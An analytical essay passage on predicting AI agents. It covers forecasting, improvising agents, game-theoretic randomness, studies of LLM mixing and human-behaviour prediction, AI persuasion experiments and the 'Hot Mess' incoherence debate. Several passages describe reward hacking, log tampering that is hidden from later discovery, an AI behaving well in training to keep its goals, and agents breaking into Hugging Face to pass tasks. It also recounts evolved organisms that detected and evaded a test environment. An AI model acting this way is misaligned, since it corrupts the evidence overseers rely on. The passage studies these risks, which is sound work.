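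AI Impacts therefore disagrees with part of Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where events are chaotic, but thinks it still brings some. It doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Even a small advantage can matter if an agent uses it often. An agent that makes the better choice 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%, has about an 89% chance of getting more than half of 1,000 independent decisions right.

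### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting contests are one way to find out how far ahead extra intelligence helps. Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies unusually accurate forecasters. Tetlock advises forecasters to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A contest can test this only if its questions allow more skilled forecasters to score better. Contests often use the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the available evidence supports a 90% chance, a forecaster who says 90% will score 0.09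 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.18.

Some questions offer no such advantage. Suppose the best anyone can do is to know that similar events happen 30% of the time. Everyone who knows this will score 0.21 on average, however clever they are. If most of a contest's questions were like this, people and machines would get similar scores overall, even if the machines were much better at the rest. Organisers should therefore compare scores separately for events a week, a month and a year away. If Barak and Edelman are right, any AI lead should shrink at the longest range.

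Such a result would be only partly reassuring, because forecasters in a contest only watch events, while an agent can also change them. For example, a company that cannot predict next year's price of steel can sign a contract that fixes what it will pay.

### Danger without a long plan

In a long reply to Barak and Edelman's essay, one writer accepts much of their argument, agreeing that AI will probably be best at short, well-defined work. The writer is also sceptical that an AI would outwit humanity with an incomprehensible strategy, but argues that danger could arise without such a strategy.

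Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how the software performs in its first hour of use. The AI can earn the reward by writing good software, but also by hiding error reports or altering the logs, which takes only short-range skill. Weeks later somebody discovers the tampering, and the company trains the AI not to do it again. The AI might learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only where the company will not find out later. In the second case, an AI with ordinary planning ability has a reason to care about what people discover in the distant future.

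Barak and Edelman had argued that training on short tasks gives a system no reason to sacrifice anything now for a later gain. Their example is GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of a text. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, another "blah" is easy to predict. A model maximizing its total score over its own writing could accept a few bad predictions at the start and then write "blah" forever, but GPT-3 does not do this. The reply does not dispute the example, but argues that a company may lengthen the training by punishing mistakes that it discovers much later.

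The reply also describes an AI that already has some long-range goal during training and might behave well to keep the training from changing it. The author guessed in 2022 that tampering had about a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem, and that this second possibility had about a 25% chance of becoming a serious one, but called the first guess wild. Edelman answered that businesses would notice tampering because it would cost them money, and that some of the deception would probably come to light. Whether that is enough depends on who is harmed, since a company has less reason to investigate damage to other people.

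An observer can imagine tampering without difficulty and would recognise it at once if she saw it, but it corrupts the evidence she uses for her forecasts. If an AI has altered the logs, her record of how its surprising moves turned out will be wrong too. Carefully studying the AI's long-range planning ability would not help her foresee this.

### Foreseeing an agent that improvises

Suppose two tourists are spending a week in a city. One has written an itinerary, and the other decides each morning what to do. Anyone who reads the itinerary on Monday knows where the first tourist will be on Thursday. The second tourist has no itinerary to read, and even he does not know on Monday where he will be on Thursday.

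A language model that improvises is hard to foresee for the same reason. An observer may correctly find no long plan in its reasoning, but she cannot conclude from this that it will do nothing harmful next week. Because each new decision depends on the situation at the time, she can make good short-range forecasts if she keeps looking, but forecasts made far in advance are likely to fail.

On the other hand, an agent that decides anew each day what to do may abandon its aim. If it has a 95% chance of continuing with a project each day, it has only a 21% chance of still working on it after 30 days. If the daily chance is 99.5%, the 30-day chance is 86%. Poor planning therefore offers some protection against schemes that take months of steady effort.

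This protection disappears if something keeps reminding the agent of its aim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not planned to when they set up their message board, but their unsolved tasks always gave them a reason to look for another way to pass. An obstacle like this can keep an agent working toward its aim without a plan, so an observer who wants to know whether an improvising agent will persist should look for one.

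### Whether notes, tools and colleagues supply the missing planning

Developers compensate for language models' weak planning with aids like the diaries, reminders and assistants that people use. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, models in that test can process about 69,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, but a full run produces 60 to 100 million, so the system automatically removes older material. A model can save notes and set reminders, and without them it would have no record in March of a promise that a supplier made in January.

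Tools help most where they can catch a mistake. A program that rejects an order for more stock than the machine can hold turns a possible loss into a small delay, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much such corrections matter over hundreds of steps. But when a reminder prompts the model to renegotiate prices in June, the model still has to decide what price to ask for.

The evidence from real shops does not show which kind of help matters most. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that Anthropic's office shop lost money at first and did better in a second phase. Between the phases, the experimenters introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles for other agents, all at once. Dividing the work is not enough by itself, since the newspaper's kiosk failed even though it had an AI chief executive. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, every kind of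 team did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. An experiment that gave the same model one kind of help at a time would be much more informative.

Notes also help the observer. A model that can see only a small part of its own history has to write a long plan down or work it out again each time, and she can read what it writes. She could also copy the simulation halfway through the year, delete the notes from the copy, and run both versions. If the copy abandons a strategy that the original still follows, the notes probably contained the plan, and reading them would have warned her of it.

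## Unpredictability by choice and by accident

An agent can make itself unpredictable on purpose without being faster, better informed or wiser than the people watching it. For example, if it chooses its next move by tossing a coin, reading the plans saved in its notes won't help an observer predict that move. An agent can also surprise people by accident, because it searches where they don't look or because it makes different mistakes each time it runs.

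### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Suppose the observer wins a round if the choices match, so she has to guess what the agent will choose. If the agent prefers heads, or follows a pattern she can discover, she will win more than half the rounds. But if the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, she will win 50% of them in the long run, whatever she does. Knowing everything about the agent except how the next toss will land would not help her, even if she were a superintelligence and the agent were a child.

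To do better than this, the agent has to predict her. Suppose it correctly predicts 70% of her guesses and always chooses the opposite of the guess it expects. She will be right only 30% of the time. If she notices, she could reverse her first thoughts, but that works only until the agent expects it. Her safest reply is to toss a coin herself, because the agent can't predict the toss and she will be right 50% of the time again.

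If she were guessing coin flips, she would get 30 or fewer right out of 100 only about once in 25,000 attempts, so a score that low against the agent is strong evidence that it is predicting her. A score near 50 is no evidence that the agent has superior ability.

Tossing a coin doesn't hurt the agent here because heads and tails are equally good, but RandomBlue's random choices do hurt it because some chess moves are much worse than others. When the options differ in value, an agent that wants to be unpredictable has to choose its probabilities carefully.

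### Poker programs

Poker players face this problem whenever they bluff. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who always calls wins $200 once for every two times he loses $100, so on average calling gains him nothing, the same as folding. Even if he knows the player's exact bluffing rate, he can't profit from it unless he can tell which bets are bluffs.

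In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program that had worked out such probabilities for all of two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent who knew all the probabilities could win, on average, less than a thousandth of the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. With a big blind of $10, that is less than a cent. The researchers put the strategy online, so anyone could look up how often Cepheus would raise with a given hand.

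Two years later Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the no-limit game, in which players choose how much to bet. The professionals looked for weaknesses each evening, and overnight the program improved its replies to the bet sizes they had been trying. Random choices kept them from exploiting Libratus, but it won because it had calculated better probabilities than the ones they were using.

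### Language models without a coin

Language models choose each word partly at random, which might suit them to this kind of play. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six of them on a lopsided version of matching pennies. In one variant, the model earns $800 if both players choose A, $200 if both choose B, and $100 if they differ. The opponent earns $200 if they differ and $100 if they match.

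The model should choose A only half the time, despite the $800 prize. If it chose A more often, the opponent would choose B, and the model would usually get $100. But when the six models reasoned before answering, they chose the option with the big prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time. An opponent who always chose B would earn about $197 a round against a model that chose A 97% of the time, compared with $150 against a model that chose each option half the time.

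Many replies worked out the right probabilities but then picked one option anyway. One said it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Foster also told the models which probabilities to use. When the two probabilities differed, models that reasoned nearly always chose the more likely option, even when told to choose it only two times in three. When told to choose each option equally often and able to see their earlier choices, five of the six models switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An observer who guessed the opposite of the last choice would have been right at least 80% of the time for these five models. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12 of 48.

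A tool that supplied random numbers made a large difference, provided the model used it.

| Model | Average error without the tool, given the probabilities | With the tool | Use of the tool in the lopsided game | Could an opponent still profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | Nearly always | Not measurably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | Not measurably |
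| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% with the biggest prize | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | Yes |

Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied the choices of the four models in the last rows could earn about 4% to 14% more against them than against perfect play. Nemotron's results show that using random numbers is not enough, because a model can still use the wrong probabilities.

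The three commercial models in the study are not their companies' flagships, and the prizes were imaginary. An agent that can run programs can generate random numbers at any time. An observer therefore shouldn't count on models staying this predictable, especially if somebody has told them to be unpredictable and given them the probabilities to use.

### Predicting what people will choose

To push an observer below 50%, an agent has to find patterns in her guesses. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, looked for this ability in rock-paper-scissors. In an earlier experiment, 411 people had played 300-round games, each against one of 15 simple programs. The researchers had language models play the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against programs with fixed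 habits, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually caught up, and neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complicated of these programs.

The researchers then had an AI system write short programs that imitated each kind of player. The program for people predicted the opponent by counting how often it had played each move, which takes three counts. The programs for the Gemini models also tracked what the opponent tended to play after each previous move, which takes nine, and the one for GPT 5.1 used 27. Suppose an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order. It plays each move a third of the time, so the three counts don't help predict its next move, but the nine show which move follows which.

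This is evidence that models can detect patterns better than people can, but only when the opponents are programs. Some of the 15 programs adapted by trying to predict the player's next move, which makes them more like an observer who is also trying to predict the player. Both people and models had only limited success at exploiting those predictions.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to predict people's behavior. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and the other 10% for testing.

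Centaur assigned a probability to each choice people made in the test data. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%, since e^(−0.44) = 0.64. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also predicted people well in some kinds of experiment absent from its training data.

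In another test, Centaur took the place of human participants who predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial agent in four economic games. It predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. The human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial agent, so Binz and colleagues count Centaur's low score there as a sign that it behaves like a person. An agent trying to outwit both people and machines would want to predict both well.

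*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical doubts about treating Centaur as a model of how the mind works. Those doubts matter less for forecasting, because an agent can exploit a correct prediction without knowing how the person reached the choice. It matters more that most people in psychology experiments are not trying to hide what they'll do next.

### Changing people's minds

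An agent that can influence an observer's beliefs has less need to predict them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

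| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. During coaching, they could practise with the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI systems.

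The advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasiveness as true ones. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that the AI had special insight into people's minds, and an observer who knew its method could have described most of its messages in advance.

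In the last experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more to Save the Children than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers followed up with participants in the opinion experiments a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to almost nothing.

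Neither the Centaur study nor the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a model can outguess an observer. Centaur predicted people who were not playing against it, and the persuasion study measured opinions about policy and donations, not forecasts of what the AI would do. A direct test would have people play many rounds of matching pennies for money against a model that could talk to them between rounds. If they scored well below 50%, the model would be predicting or steering them. They could protect themselves by tossing a coin, or by writing down their guesses before the conversation.

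### Surprises from a weak search

An agent can do something people never thought of without understanding them or being good at very much. Suppose an engineer considers only 50 of 1,000 possible designs because she judges from experience that the other 950 are hopeless, and she is right about 940 of them. A program that tests all 1,000 can find the ten good designs she missed, even though it doesn't understand engineering. If there were a billion designs and each test took a second, the program would need more than 30 years to test them all, and she would be far ahead of it.

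Digital evolution is an example of such a search. Programs or simulated bodies reproduce with random changes, and the computer keeps the ones that score best. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of other researchers published a collection of surprises from this work. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move quickly. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of legs and fell over, which gave them a high speed while they fell. Anyone who saw the trick could understand it without special knowledge.

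In another case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. After a while, reproduction sped up anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, some organisms evolved to reproduce faster only part of the time, depending on the inputs. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then speed up outside the test environment.

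These organisms used much the same tactic as a bluffing poker player, although they could not think. Their surprises served a purpose, since every change that survived helped them to reproduce. They surprised Ofria without being cleverer than he was, and he eventually stopped them by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have outcompeted its ancestors.

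### Errors that change from run to run

An agent can also be unpredictable because it fails in a different way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is of this kind. They wanted to know whether very capable systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal.

They started from a standard result in statistics:

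error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one run to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average answer is 0.8. This is 0.2 short of the correct value, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together they give a total error of 0.20, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. The table compares this model with two others.

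| Performance on 100 yes-or-no questions | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every question | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Always right on 80, always wrong on the other 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Right 20% of the time on every question | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

The first two models get the same average score, but anyone who has seen the second model's answers can predict all of them next time. Such consistency let Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo repeatedly. The first and third models are equally hard to predict, since an observer's best guess about either will be right 80% of the time, but their error-incoherence is very different. Error-incoherence describes what kind of errors a model makes, so an observer who wants to know how predictable the model is should look at the variance itself.

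Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and ran the model three times with each. Because these questions have more than two possible answers, the researchers measured the difference between sets of probabilities instead of using squared distances. Two other versions of the calculation gave similar results.

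The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held across attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget did not increase error-incoherence, and slightly reduced it for every model except Sonnet 4.

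The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

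Averaging several answers reduces error, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If the first model in the table averaged four answers, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence to 0.5. With sixteen answers, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.2. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average several attempts.

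Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They add that people could still train an AI to steadily pursue a badly chosen goal.

### What the critics dispute

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A superintelligence that rarely made mistakes would score close to 1 on incoherence if those mistakes were random, yet it could still be capable of pursuing a goal that people would hate. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. The critic also thinks the paper and its blog post overstated the results for larger models,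 and that experiments on small models cannot support conclusions about superintelligence.

One reader of the critique added that the best strategy in many games is random. A perfect player of matching pennies varies its choices from round to round, so the measure could count its skill as noise. A player who tosses a fair coin has an error-incoherence of 0.5 if the winning choice is taken as the correct answer.

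One author conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another author, agreed that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and the authors revised it. But he defended the paper, saying that the relationship with model size was complicated and that two of the three main comparisons showed error-incoherence rising with intelligence. One of those two is a survey in which people judged the intelligence and coherence of various animals, people, organisations and AI systems, so it measures impressions rather than errors.

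Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a model whose errors are mostly random is safer than one whose errors are consistent. If it pursued a wrong goal, it would probably not pursue the same one in every copy or for very long. An AI that was secretly scheming would consistently cause outcomes its developers did not want, which the study would count as bias. In reply to a similar argument, the critic had said that such an AI could behave well for as long as anybody was measuring it. Both may be right, because the tests would show bias if the scheming affected the AI's answers, but not if the AI waited until after the tests to act on its scheme.

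Another critic accepts that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can do this for almost any of them. Long attempts would then vary more whichever model made them, and the study's comparison of long and short attempts at the same question can't rule this out. Even if the critic is right, an observer should be less confident that a model would reach the same answer again when it has reasoned for unusually long.

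### Running the system beforehand

The simplest way to find out what a system will do is to run a copy, as the chess novice could with her opponent's program. One run is enough if the system always does the same thing in the same situation. An observer could even predict a poker program's bluffs if she knew its cards and the random numbers it would use.

Language models usually draw new random numbers on every run, so a trial shows only one possible outcome. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, 30 trials will miss it 74% of the time, and a tester would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model does it in one run in 1,000, 100 trials will probably miss it, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a million runs.

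Two runs of a model on the same long job may soon take different paths. Suppose the job involves 20 decisions between two options, and the model has a 90% chance of making its usual choice each time. Two runs will agree on any one decision 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the decisions are independent, the runs will agree on all 20 only about 2% of the time. They may still reach the same result, so a tester should compare the results of trial runs before deciding that the model is unpredictable.

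Consistent trials can also mislead her if the real situation differs from the one she tried. In Foster's game with a top prize of $400, Gemma 4 answered 12 versions of the question without reasoning. The versions differed only in the letters and the order of the options. Gemma 4 chose the option with the big prize in all 240 replies to the six versions that listed it first, and in none of the replies to the six that listed it second. An observer who had tried only one version 40 times would have seen 40 identical choices, but could have mispredicted every choice when the options were reversed.

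She can guard against this by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list, and checking whether the behaviour changes. She should also include things the agent will meet in practice, such as messages from other agents. She can't reproduce some of these. A rival company will react to what the agent does, for example, and she can only guess at that reaction in a simulation. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, as Ofria's organisms did, and repeating the test would not reveal the difference.
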